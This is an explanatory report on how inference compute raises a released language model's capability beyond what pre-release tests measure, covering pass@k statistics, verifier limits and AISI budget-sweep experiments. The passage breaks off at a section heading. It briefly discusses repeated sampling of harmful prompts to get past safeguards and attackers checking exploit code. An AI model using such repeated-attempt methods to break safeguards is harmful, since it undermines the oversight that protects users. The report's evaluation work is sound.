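# How a released AI model's capability grows as users spend more inference compute

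## What is fixed when a model is released, and what is not

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Developers normally stop changing the weights when they release the model. But what the model can do for a user also depends on inference compute, the computation used to run it on a task. One user may stop it after a few seconds, while another leaves it working for days or gives it the same problem a thousand times. Developers and government testers judge models largely by tests before release, and every such test limits how much compute the model can use. Decisions about release and safeguards rely on those tests, so it matters how much more the same weights can do when users later exceed that limit.

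### A test that stops too early

In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) tested how a limit on answer length affects the score of a single checkpoint (a saved set of weights). The checkpoint was Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, and the test set was GSM8K's 1,319 school-level math word problems. Between runs, Verma changed only the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model could write in an answer. With an extreme limit of eight tokens, the model scored 0.08%, or one correct answer. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it scored 93.18%.

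The model was doing the same thing in both runs, but the software cut its answers short at eight tokens, so this is not a gain in skill. A word problem takes several steps of working before the final number appears, and eight tokens barely cover an opening phrase. Verma found that every answer ran into the limit at eight tokens, compared with 0.2% at 1,024. Because the software picked the most probable token at every step, the short answers should be the first eight tokens of the long ones, apart from small numerical differences.

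With a 256-token limit, the model scored 51.55%, and 59.2% of its answers hit the limit. Someone who saw only the score might conclude that the model can do about half of school arithmetic. Doubling the limit to 512 raised the score to 92.04%, and doubling it again added 1.14 points, so the curve had reached its plateau, where more compute adds little. Even there, some of the remaining errors may come from how the final answer is extracted rather than from the model. Verma applied three different extraction rules to the same text at the 512-token limit and got scores from 54.59% to 90.37%. With reasoning mode on and a 256-token limit, the model scored 8.4% because it used all its tokens on reasoning before it began its answer, so the low score doesn't show that reasoning made it worse at arithmetic.

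Long tasks are harder to judge, because an agent (a model that acts through tools over many steps) can run out of budget when it is close to success or when it is making no progress. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) asked agents to turn their own abilities into cheap, reusable artifacts within 5 million tokens, and many runs hit that limit. When the researchers repeated those runs without the limit, some agents improved substantially. But many weak results were unrelated to the limit, and some agents produced poor work without reaching it. The paper also treats staying within a budget as a skill, which is fair, but it means that a failure at the limit can be due partly to the test and partly to the agent.

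A test that shows no improvement from extra compute can mislead in the same way. Compute may not help with that task, or something in the test may have kept it from helping, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The study lists caps on the number of turns, timeouts and poor handling of long transcripts among the possible obstacles. Longer runs can also make performance worse.

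### Weights, tokens, scaffolds and elicitation

Models released under the same product name can have different weights. Anthropic gave AISI two checkpoints of a model called Mythos Preview, and McFadyen and colleagues note that the newer one was the first model to solve both of AISI's cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks) from start to finish. Because the two checkpoints are different models, comparing them provides no evidence about the effect of extra compute.

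Token counts for the same work can differ greatly depending on what is counted. Verma's limit applied only to tokens the model wrote. The token budgets of McFadyen and colleagues include everything the model reads, writes and reasons through in one attempt, and ranged from 5 million to 30 million tokens on their main benchmarks. Counting what the model reads can add many tokens because an agent may reread its own growing transcript at each step.

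The software around a model, called its scaffold, gives the model tools, memory, repeated attempts or helper agents, and often determines how long a run can usefully continue. For instance, a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When the transcript passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold that McFadyen and colleagues used replaced the earlier parts with a summary the model had written, which let the run continue without changing the model's weights.

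Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) explains the underlying distinction between competence, which is having a capability, and performance, which is showing it. Testers can observe only performance. *Frontier Lag* (2026) therefore argues that a claim about what a model can do is really a claim about one testing configuration if it omits how the testers elicited the performance. How hard testers should try is a matter of judgement. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), bases the effort on the resources of the people who might misuse the model. This rule is sensible, but the developer has to guess what those people will be able to spend.

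### How a user spends more

The easiest way to use more inference compute is a high-budget mode, a product setting (often called something like "pro" or "max") that spends much more compute on each request. The user changes a menu option or a line of code and pays more. Testers also choose a setting. For example, McFadyen and colleagues ran OpenAI's models at "high" reasoning effort and Anthropic's at "xhigh".

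A user can also run a scaffold for longer, so that the agent can try something, see it fail, and go back. AISI's *More compute, more capability* calls this serial use of compute, and contrasts it with parallel use, in which the user runs several separate attempts in the hope that one succeeds. Repeated attempts need no improvement in the scaffold, but the user needs some way to tell which attempt worked. A user can test a piece of attack code by running it, but someone with twenty different answers to a medical question may be no better off than with one. AISI's results are consistent with this. The gains from compute appear strongest in code, cybersecurity and mathematics, where an agent can check its work, while on HealthBench, a test of clinical answers, every model stopped improving within the usual budget.

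In practice users combine all of these. A high-budget mode may run several agents in parallel to answer one request, and the person paying for it may not know.

### The assumption that a test before release stays true

Much of AI safety practice assumes that a test before release describes the model for as long as it is in use. Few people would explicitly defend this assumption, which follows from the order in which testing and release happen. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages (research, use inside the company, and use outside it), with an evaluation of the model and its safeguards at each stage and a safety review before the next. Outside use is the last stage. OpenAI monitors most of that use, which may catch misuse but does not measure again what the model can do with a larger inference budget.

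*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls the wider approach model-level governance. This approach assumes that a model's capabilities depend mainly on the compute and data used to train it. Laws that single out models by their training compute rely on the same assumption, and Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that heavy spending on inference would undermine such laws. Goemans and colleagues describe three ways the approach could weaken. Developers may fail to bring out a capability that users later find, they may find a capability but be unable to contain it, or the harm from missing one may grow. Their paper deals with the first.

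They sort the improvements that come from outside the base model into three main kinds:

- **Inference gain** comes from spending more compute when the model runs.
- **Systems gain** comes from what people build around or onto a model after its standard training, such as tools, elaborate prompts, scaffolds with several agents, and fine-tuning for a narrow use.
- **Asset gain** comes from joining the model to something its developer never had, such as classified data or a government's list of undisclosed software flaws.

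This report covers inference gain, and systems gain where it consumes compute. It excludes fine-tuning, which changes the weights. It would also exclude continual learning, a possible future development discussed by Goemans and colleagues, in which a model keeps updating its weights while in use. Inference gain and systems gain cannot always be separated cleanly. In an example Goemans and colleagues give, an agent searching for security flaws relies on its scaffold to recognise a flaw and on compute to look in very many places.

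Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that the base model still limits what any scaffold or budget can achieve. The best-known demonstrations used models at or near the frontier, including Big Sleep, a Google system that joined a language model to a code browser and a debugger and found a previously unknown software flaw. Goemans and colleagues answer that more people may become able to reach a dangerous result even if the best models still achieve the highest results, and they propose measures from forecasting to monitoring after release. The objection is a good argument against the idea that enough compute will make any model equal to any other. But it gives little support to the assumption about testing, because a frontier model can itself do more at a large budget than its testers saw at a small one.

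The same gap affects a recent proposal to compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argued for this on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). A week later OpenAI proposed using perplexity, alongside other evaluations, to set common benchmarks for the industry, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Perplexity is attractive because it is a property of the weights and doesn't change with how much inference compute users use, but for the same reason it misses the capability that this compute adds. Pachocki concedes, in a passage that Mint's *Explained* reproduces, that step-by-step reasoning drastically raises a model's capabilities without changing its perplexity.

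### Three claims that people often merge

When a model does something in December that it did not do in its tests in June, people tend to say it "got better", by which they may mean any of three things.

The model may have improved, which requires new weights. This happens when a developer serves a new checkpoint under an old name, in which case the June tests were run on a different model.

Or the measurement may have improved. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes at a given success rate. AISI estimated that one recent model's 80% time horizon on cyber tasks was about 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 4 hours with 50 million. The weights were the same in both cases, so anyone willing to pay for 50 million tokens could have had the longer horizon from the day of release, even though the test with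 the smaller budget did not measure it.

Finally, more people may be able to afford the same performance as token prices fall. Suppose a task takes a model 50 million tokens. At $10 per million tokens the run costs $500, and at $1 it costs $50. Neither the model nor anyone's knowledge of it has changed, but many more people can now have the task done. AISI also notes that a capability that is prohibitively expensive at one time may become accessible later as token prices fall.

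The three call for different responses. New weights need a new test. If the measurement was too low, the risk was there at release and the testers missed it, so the remedy is to test with a larger budget before release. A fall in price can raise the risk from a model that testers measured accurately. No test before release would have prevented that, although a test at a high budget would have given warning. A scaffold written after release is harder to classify, because the weights are the same and the tests may have been accurate, yet users now have a better system than anyone had at release.

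### Risk thresholds, and what counts as evidence

A risk threshold is a level of capability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of capability and sets two levels. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one at the Critical level could open new routes. These definitions may change, since Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework in August. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that it had placed a model at the Critical level for the first time. It did so because Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction. OpenAI's explanation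 includes tools and access as conditions but doesn't mention the amount of compute. A model could therefore fall below a threshold with one amount of compute and meet it with another, even though its weights are the same.

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether that happens to real models, and how often. Arithmetic gives exact answers for repeated attempts if each attempt is independent, but real attempts may not be. Controlled experiments change the compute budget and keep the model, tasks and scaffold the same, so they can show that compute caused a gain. However, they use benchmarks, where the tasks are tidier than most work. McFadyen and colleagues also deliberately kept their methods simple, and regard their results as a lower bound on what users could get.

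Evaluators' budget sweeps come closer to measuring the harms in question. On its two cyber ranges, AISI found gains of up to 59% when it raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, which required no particular skill from the operator. Such tests are expensive, and AISI warns that the samples for another set of its cyber results were too small to determine the true success rates precisely. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) sets a useful standard, under which the most credible comparison takes one completed run and estimates what the score would have been had it stopped sooner. However, an agent might have worked differently if it had known it had a smaller budget. The method also reveals little if the original run had a low cap, which is why the paper does not treat a nearly flat result for one DeepSeek model as proof that the model cannot use more compute.

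A record set by running an existing model with a lot of inference compute proves that the result is possible. It is weak evidence of how often the same amount of compute would succeed, because people seldom publish failed runs. Comparisons across models cover more ground but are harder to interpret, since the models differ in training as well as in the inference compute used. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, found that scores level off beyond some number of tokens in every release period it examined. AISI saw no levelling off on its cyber ranges up to 100 million tokens. These findings can both be right, as they cover different tasks and models. Developers' own documents are the best source on what a company tested and what it promised to test again. But if a document gives a score without the amount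 of inference compute used, an outsider cannot tell whether the score had levelled off or would have kept rising with more compute.

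## How success rises with more attempts and longer runs

A model that usually fails at a task may still succeed for a user who tries often enough. How often depends on p, the probability that a single attempt succeeds. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the others, the probability that all k of them fail is 1 − p multiplied by itself k times. In every other case at least one attempt succeeds. Researchers call the probability of this pass@k:

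pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% after ten attempts, 63% after 100, and 99.3% after 500. Ten attempts give almost ten times the chance of one attempt because they rarely produce more than one success. Later attempts add less because the user has often already succeeded by then.

### What a run of failures can rule out

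A tester has to work in reverse, inferring p from the results of some attempts. If a model fails all ten attempts, p could still be as high as 26%. At that value, ten straight failures would happen about 5% of the time, and testers using the usual 95% standard reject only values of p that would make the result rarer than that. After a hundred straight failures, the limit falls to about 3%. For larger tests with no successes, it is close to three divided by the number of failures. The Clopper–Pearson bound also covers tests with some successes, and *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) gives a short proof of it. After one success in a hundred attempts, p could be as high as 4.7%.

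Even if a model's success rate is below the 3% limit, a user who makes enough attempts can still be likely to succeed. Suppose the true success rate is 0.3% per attempt. A tester who makes 100 attempts would then see all of them fail 74% of the time, while a user who makes 1,000 attempts with the same model would succeed at least once 95% of the time.

Showing that p is small takes many failed attempts. According to a formula in *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026), a tester needs 299 failures in a row to claim that p is below 1%, and 2,995 to claim that it is below 0.1%. To be 95% confident that a user with 1,000 attempts has less than a 5% chance of success, the tester needs about 58,000 failures in a row, or about 58 times the user's number of attempts. This ratio is the same for any large number of attempts. At $500 a run, the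 price of 50 million tokens in the earlier example, 58,000 runs would cost about $29 million.

Published tests are much smaller. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audits how developers report results at or near zero. Anthropic's result was a count of challenges, with 30 attempts at each, while in a Gemini report the number of attempts ranged from 5 to 30 depending on the challenge's complexity. If those attempts were independent, the success rate per attempt, p, could still be as high as 9.5% after 30 failures on a challenge, and as high as 45% after five. According to the audit, though, such counts shouldn't be treated as independent trials. Pooling the challenges doesn't help either, because 600 failures spread evenly over 20 tasks are still only 30 on each.

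When a test does produce successes, putting the observed success rate into the formula gives an answer that is too low on average. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex model, therefore estimates pass@k as the share of all possible sets of k recorded attempts that include at least one success. For two successes in 200 attempts, this gives a pass@100 of 75%, whereas the formula with p = 1% gives 63%. But the method needs at least k recorded attempts, so it can't extend a small test's results to a larger budget.

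### Why the average over many tasks rises slowly

Because p varies between the tasks in a benchmark, applying the formula to the average p doesn't give the average success rate over several attempts. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an example from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, solved the problems 27% of the time on average. If p were 27% for every problem, ten attempts would solve 96% of them. Using each problem's own success rate gives only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

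Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain the pattern that results. On any one task, failure falls exponentially, as each further attempt multiplies it by the same factor, 1 − p. They confirmed this on 128 mathematics problems and on 159 harmful prompts that testers used in attempts to get past models' safeguards. But averaged over the tasks, failure often fell as a power law, in which it takes a tenfold increase in attempts to multiply failure by a fixed factor. (Their measure is the negative logarithm of the success rate, which nearly equals the failure rate once failures are rare.)

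Suppose the chance p of solving a task in one attempt is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a benchmark's tasks. The average chance of failing all k attempts is then the average of (1 − p)^k, which is 1/(k + 1). About 9% of tasks therefore remain unsolved after ten attempts, 1% after 100 and 0.1% after 1,000. A single task with p = 50% has a 0.1% chance of remaining unsolved after only ten attempts. The average falls more slowly because the easy tasks are solved early. After 100 attempts nearly all the unsolved tasks have p below 5%, and after 1,000 nearly all have p below 0.5%.

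Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the average failure rate after k attempts falls as k^(−b) when the number of tasks with single-attempt success rate p follows p^(b − 1) near p = 0, and, under mild conditions, only then. A smaller b means that more tasks have success rates near zero. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, calculate that halving the failure rate takes 2^(1/b) times as many attempts, which is twice as many when b = 1 and about ten times as many when b = 0.3. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes the practical result as a plateau, since solving each new problem may cost more than anyone will pay. The power law doesn't always hold. One Llama model complied with every harmful prompt within the attempts allowed, so it had no group of very hard tasks, and its average failure rate fell faster than a power law.

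A benchmark average can therefore rise slowly while success on a particular task rises steeply. For someone worried about one specific attack, the relevant number is p for that attack, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If p is 1%, 500 attempts may make success nearly certain, even while the benchmark score rises by only a few points.

### Recognising the success

pass@k counts a task as solved if any attempt was right, whether or not the user could tell which one. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) gives the name "generation-verification gap" to the difference between pass@k and the success rate after the user has picked an answer. How large it is depends on how the user picks.

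Users get the full benefit of pass@k when they have an automatic checker that never accepts a wrong answer, such as a program that verifies formal proofs. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) point out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that a checker that rejects some right answers does limited harm, because the user can keep generating. If it rejects half of the right answers, the effect is the same as halving p. A checker that accepts wrong answers does more harm, because more attempts also produce more wrong answers.

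Iyengar gives an exact formula for this. Let the checker accept a right answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. Each attempt then yields an accepted right answer with probability a = tp, and an accepted answer of any kind with probability s = tp + f(1 − p). If the user makes k attempts and picks at random among the accepted answers, the chance of ending up with a right one is

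(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^k)

The second part approaches 1 as k grows, so success approaches but never exceeds a/s, the share of accepted answers that are right. The table applies the formula to a task with p = 1% and a checker that accepts every right answer.

| Attempts | Checker makes no errors | Checker accepts 0.1% of wrong answers | Checker accepts 1% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.5% | 9.2% |
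| 100 | 63% | 61% | 44% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 91% | 50% |

At ten attempts the checker's errors hardly matter, but at 500 attempts an error rate of 1% halves the user's chance of getting a right answer. The checker must be more accurate when successes are rarer. If p were 0.01%, a user with the checker in the last column would get a right answer only about 1% of the time, however many attempts they made.

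Stroebl and colleagues measured this effect on short programming tasks. They collected solutions that passed each task's original tests and ran them against a more thorough set. Weaker models' solutions failed the thorough tests more often, so some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. When the researchers penalized wrong code that passed the original tests, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for some weak models it was zero. These results depend on poor tests, so they apply less to an attacker who can see directly whether an exploit has given them access to the target system.

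A user who has no way to check answers can take the most common one, a method called voting that works for questions with one short answer. Bay and Yearick analysed 256 attempts by a small Llama model at each of 500 mathematics problems. At least one attempt was right on 88% of the problems, but voting gave the right answer on only 45%, and its accuracy had levelled off by about 64 attempts. In Iyengar's example with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, voting levelled off near 43%, while pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, reached 98%.

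Voting stops helping once it has identified the model's most common answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time. Twenty attempts include a right answer 99% of the time, but a large enough vote almost always returns the wrong one. The right answer can win without a majority when the wrong answers are scattered. In Bay and Yearick's data, the model was right more than half the time on only 20% of problems, but voting got more than 20% of them right because the wrong answers were scattered.

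Scattering can also hurt voting when it splits the right answers. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) analyses tasks with more than one right answer. If a model gives each of two valid answers 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time, the wrong answer wins the vote even though the model is right 60% of the time. Working programs are seldom identical, so voting on program text is of little use.

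A user can instead ask another model to judge the answers. This works on essays or plans that no program can check, but judges tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 (a 500-problem version of MATH) were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Taking a majority vote may then make the results worse. Suppose a judge accepts a right answer 95% of the time and a plausible wrong one 70% of the time. A majority of three independent calls accepts them 99% and 78% of the time. The acceptance rate rises by a larger factor for the wrong answer, so a smaller share of the accepted answers is right. Iyengar's data met this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Using different models as judges only partly helps, because they also make some of the same mistakes. Bay and Yearick cite a measurement in which nine judge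 models were equivalent to about two independent votes.

### What a longer run adds

The formula for pass@k assumes that every attempt starts afresh. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that this excludes methods that use earlier attempts, such as repairing code after reading its error messages. An agent on one long run can make such repairs and keep the parts of a solution that already work.

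If a task has 20 steps and each succeeds 80% of the time, a fresh attempt completes all 20 with probability 0.8^20, or about 1.2%. A user therefore needs about 260 full attempts, or over 5,000 steps, for a 95% chance of at least one success. An agent that notices when a step has failed and repeats it needs 25 steps on average. If the task has 40 steps, the agent needs 50 on average, while a user who starts over each time needs more than 22,000 attempts for the same 95% chance. The agent has this advantage only if it can notice and undo its failures, and some mistakes, such as deleting the only copy of a file, cannot be undone.

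In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for problems about whether points in a network are connected. For some of these problems, it takes exponentially many short chains of reasoning to match one long one. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found a similar gap in tasks with many turns. Voting among short answers from Google's Gemma 3 helped only slightly, and far less than using the same number of tokens on step-by-step reasoning.

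Longer runs do not by themselves guarantee better results. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) repeatedly asked two reasoning models to revise their own answers and found that fresh parallel attempts raised pass@k more for the same number of tokens. Asking a model to revise gives it no new information, whereas a failed test does. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) found that a mixture of revision and fresh attempts worked best on harder questions, and that choosing the mixture by difficulty could beat purely parallel sampling with as little as a quarter of the compute. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model often hit its token limit on a cybersecurity benchmark, yet the analysis showed negligible gains from a larger budget.

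### Shared causes of failure, and tasks with no chance

Repeated attempts help less when they fail for the same reason. If the software always picks the most probable next token, as in Verma's arithmetic test, every attempt gives practically the same answer. Ordinary random sampling avoids this. Bay and Yearick compared five sessions of the same model on the same problems and found that its success rate on a given problem barely changed between sessions. Attempts at a mathematics question under fixed settings are well described as independent, with a constant probability of success p.

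Repeated attempts by agents on longer tasks share more, including their tools and scaffold. Suppose one setup in ten gives each attempt a 10% chance of success and the rest give none. The average chance is 1%, but if all 100 attempts use the same randomly chosen setup, at least one succeeds only 10% of the time, against 63% if each attempt uses a new setup. A tester who sees 100 failures in one setup has learned little about the others. Switching models may still leave attempts failing on the same problems, since Iyengar found that the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B on individual problems had a correlation of 0.80. *Free Lunch for Pass@k?* (2026) reports that even independent samples can repeat the same mistakes in diffusion language models, which produce text by refining many tokens together.

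A common rule of thumb treats k attempts with correlation r as equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent attempts. *UpSkill* (2026) calls this rule crude. With r = 0.1, no number of attempts counts as more than ten independent ones. Bay and Yearick show that this is the right correction for estimating an average success rate. It is a poor guide to pass@k, which has no such limit and keeps rising on any task where p is above zero.

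On some tasks p is zero. The agent may need a password it cannot obtain, or the task may require reading two million tokens when each attempt allows one million. More attempts cannot help in either case, although a larger budget per attempt could solve the second. If p is zero for a fifth of a benchmark's tasks, average pass@k can never exceed 80%. But a small p can look like zero when there are few attempts. Llama-3-8B-Instruct almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems, but within 10,000 attempts it had solved all but about 2% of the set. A few of those late successes may be lucky guesses, which become more likely over thousands of attempts when answers are short.

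### What only data can settle

However many times a model fails a task, its chance of success on each attempt could still be slightly above zero. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) shows that when some tasks in a benchmark remain unsolved, the results give a useful lower bound on the share of tasks the model could ever solve, but the upper bound stays near 100%. The same holds for pass@k when k is far larger than the number of attempts in the test.

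Extending a curve beyond the number of attempts tested requires an assumption about the hardest tasks. Kazdan and colleagues warn that the failure rate may be the sum of two power laws, one dominating early and the other late. If the average failure rate after k attempts is 0.9/k + 0.1/k^0.1, for example, it falls from 100% at one attempt to 17% at ten. A single power law through those two points predicts 0.5% at 1,000 attempts, a tenth of the true 5%.

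The formula also doesn't give p for a longer run. If a run of one million tokens has p = 1%, at least one of ten such runs will succeed 9.6% of the time, so a single run of ten million tokens is the better choice only if its chance of success is above 9.6%. On all five of their main benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models tended to gain less from splitting a fixed budget into ten runs. On FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, three of the newest models did worse with ten runs than with one long run. The comparison used only six models and twelve FrontierMath problems. If the trend is real, testers who rely on many short attempts will underestimate new models by more than they underestimated old ones.

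## Experiments that change only the inference budget

The formulas for repeated attempts need success rates, which only experiments can supply. In an early experiment of this kind, reported in *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave models with fixed weights up to 10,000 attempts at each problem in four sets, covering school mathematics, competition mathematics, formal proofs and competitive programming. They also used a fifth set, SWE-bench Lite, which consists of real issues (bug reports and requests for changes) from public software projects.

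In a test on SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, ran in a scaffold that let it search and edit the code. It made 250 attempts per issue, a limit set to keep costs down. Each attempt was a full session of work that started afresh, so the model could not learn from its earlier failures. A single attempt solved 15.9% of the issues. With 250 attempts, at least one succeeded on 56% of them. The best single-attempt system at the time, which combined GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 43%. Five attempts per issue with DeepSeek's model solved 29.6% for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue with GPT-4o in the same scaffold solved 24% for $39.

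The 56% depends on automatic checking. Brown and colleagues ran each project's unit tests (small programs that check whether code behaves correctly) on every attempt, and counted an issue as solved if any attempt passed. A programmer may have no test for a new bug's fix, and would then have to choose among 250 candidate patches. On the two mathematics sets that lacked an automatic checker, results stopped improving at about 100 attempts, whether answers were chosen by voting or by a model trained to score them. For 11.3% of the issues, the unit tests could pass or fail the same code on different runs, which makes it more likely that a wrong patch passes when there are 250 attempts. The results were similar without those issues.

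More attempts did not help every model. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, went from solving 0.02% of the competitive programming problems in one attempt to 7.1% in 10,000. Pythia, a family of small models, solved none of them in 10,000 attempts, perhaps because its training included less code. Among the models that did improve, those from the same family had curves of similar shape, so each needed about the same multiple of attempts to raise its share of solved problems from one given level to another.

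### The AISI experiment

While Brown and colleagues increased the number of attempts, McFadyen and colleagues mainly made each attempt longer. They also used much stronger models, released between May 2025 and March 2026: Anthropic's Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. Their main experiment used 398 tasks from five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. Each model did each task ten times, five with feedback on its answers and five without, for a total of nearly 24,000 runs.

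Every run used the same scaffold, ReAct, a simple loop in which the model reasons, takes an action and reads the result. The model could run code on three of the benchmarks: TerminalBench (jobs done through a computer's command line), SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software projects) and FrontierMath. It had no tools on HealthBench or Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions from many academic fields. The scaffold summarised old parts of the transcript so that a run could continue past the limit on how much text the model can read at once.

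A model could submit an answer, keep working and submit another, up to 999 times. After each submission, it received a prompt to refine the answer or try something substantially different. In the runs without feedback, the model received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. In the other runs, it received oracle feedback, which showed whether the answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points the answer had earned), and the run ended at the first fully correct answer. Models sometimes submit the same answer repeatedly, so a second model compared recent submissions and ended the run if three or more in a row were equivalent.

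The researchers counted a run as solved from its first correct submission onwards, even if the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one. They could therefore calculate the score at any smaller budget from the same run. The weights, task, scaffold and random choices were the same at each budget, so any difference in score can only come from the additional tokens.

### Gains beyond the usual budgets

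To find out what ordinary tests miss, McFadyen and colleagues compared scores at their own caps with scores at the largest token budgets in common use. They had to estimate some of those budgets because published TerminalBench results come from runs with a limit on time, and SWE-Bench Pro results from runs with a limit on turns, rather than on tokens. For these two benchmarks, they counted the tokens their own runs had used at the point where such a limit would have stopped them. Of the 61 published sources they collected across all their benchmarks, 42 gave no token limit.

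| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (upper end) | Budget in the experiment | Increase | Gain, all runs | Gain without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 10 times | 11.7 points | 11.4 points |
| HLE | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 78 times | 11.9 points | 8.3 points |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.4 times | 1.3 points | 1.3 points |
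| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 1.9 times | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 625 times | 0.3 points | 0.1 points |

The gains are hard to compare because the budgets grew by different factors. Scores on TerminalBench rose only 1.3 points, but the budget grew only by a factor of 1.4. At that rate, a tenfold increase would add about nine points, not far below the gain on FrontierMath. The budget range is too narrow for a reliable extrapolation, but all six models were still improving when they reached the TerminalBench cap. McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as still rising if its slope over the last doubling is at least one point per tenfold increase. On SWE-Bench Pro, the same calculation gives about one point per tenfold increase, so that curve was nearly flat.

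The clearest plateau is on HealthBench, where hundreds of times more compute barely raised scores. The models may have lacked medical knowledge that more thinking could not supply, but the paper mentions two other possible causes, an unsuitable scaffold and the limits of the model that graded the answers.

The gains also varied widely between models. The paper reports average gains of 11.7 ± 11.0 points on FrontierMath and 11.9 ± 10.4 on HLE. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones mostly kept improving. But there were only 12 FrontierMath tasks, each worth 8.3 points, so the average gain is about one and a half more tasks solved. The FrontierMath results are therefore good evidence that larger budgets can help with hard mathematics, but they don't give a reliable estimate of the size of the gain.

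In its own summary of this work, AISI reports a much larger gain on software, about 25% across TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. This gain is larger largely because it is measured from a lower budget. Usual budgets run from about 0.9 million to 7.3 million tokens on TerminalBench and about 0.5 million to 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro. AISI's baseline of 1 million is near the bottom of both ranges, while the gains in the table are measured from the top. Much of the improvement happens in between, so a tester who stops at 1 million tokens misses it.

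AISI's percentages also seem to be relative increases rather than percentage points. AISI reports a gain of about 22% for mathematics and academic tasks, but the HLE score rose by only 11.9 points, even from a baseline of 64,000 tokens. The average FrontierMath score rose by 11.7 points, from about 51% at 1 million tokens to 62.5% at 10 million, which is a relative increase of 23%.

### Why most runs ended early

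Allowing several submissions raised the share of solved runs on every benchmark. The gain from the first submission to the best result reached was 17.3 points on HLE, a little over 14 on both SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, 10.4 on TerminalBench and 6.4 on FrontierMath. The HealthBench gain is consistent with the flat curve because the models made 90% of it within three submissions, early in the run, and the later tokens added little. This analysis also counted a HealthBench run as solved if its best answer beat a fixed pass mark, whereas the curve used the full range of scores.

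Oracle feedback made the largest difference on HLE, where resubmission added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. It also helped somewhat on SWE-Bench Pro, but did not clearly affect success on the other three benchmarks. McFadyen and colleagues consider such feedback most realistic where a real checker exists, as for code and formal proofs. Someone with an open academic question usually has no such checker, so the 8.3-point gain from a larger budget without feedback is a better guide for them than the 11.9-point average.

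Most runs did not use their full budget. Without feedback, the share that ran out of tokens was 34.5% on TerminalBench, 7.9% on SWE-Bench Pro, 5.8% on FrontierMath, 1.9% on HLE and zero on HealthBench. The software stopped all the others because the model kept submitting equivalent answers, so a higher cap would have made no difference to them. The plateaus therefore arose partly because these models, in this scaffold, ran out of new answers before they ran out of tokens. A scaffold that pushed them towards different approaches might have kept the curves rising, but the experiment did not include one.

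### Counting any correct submission

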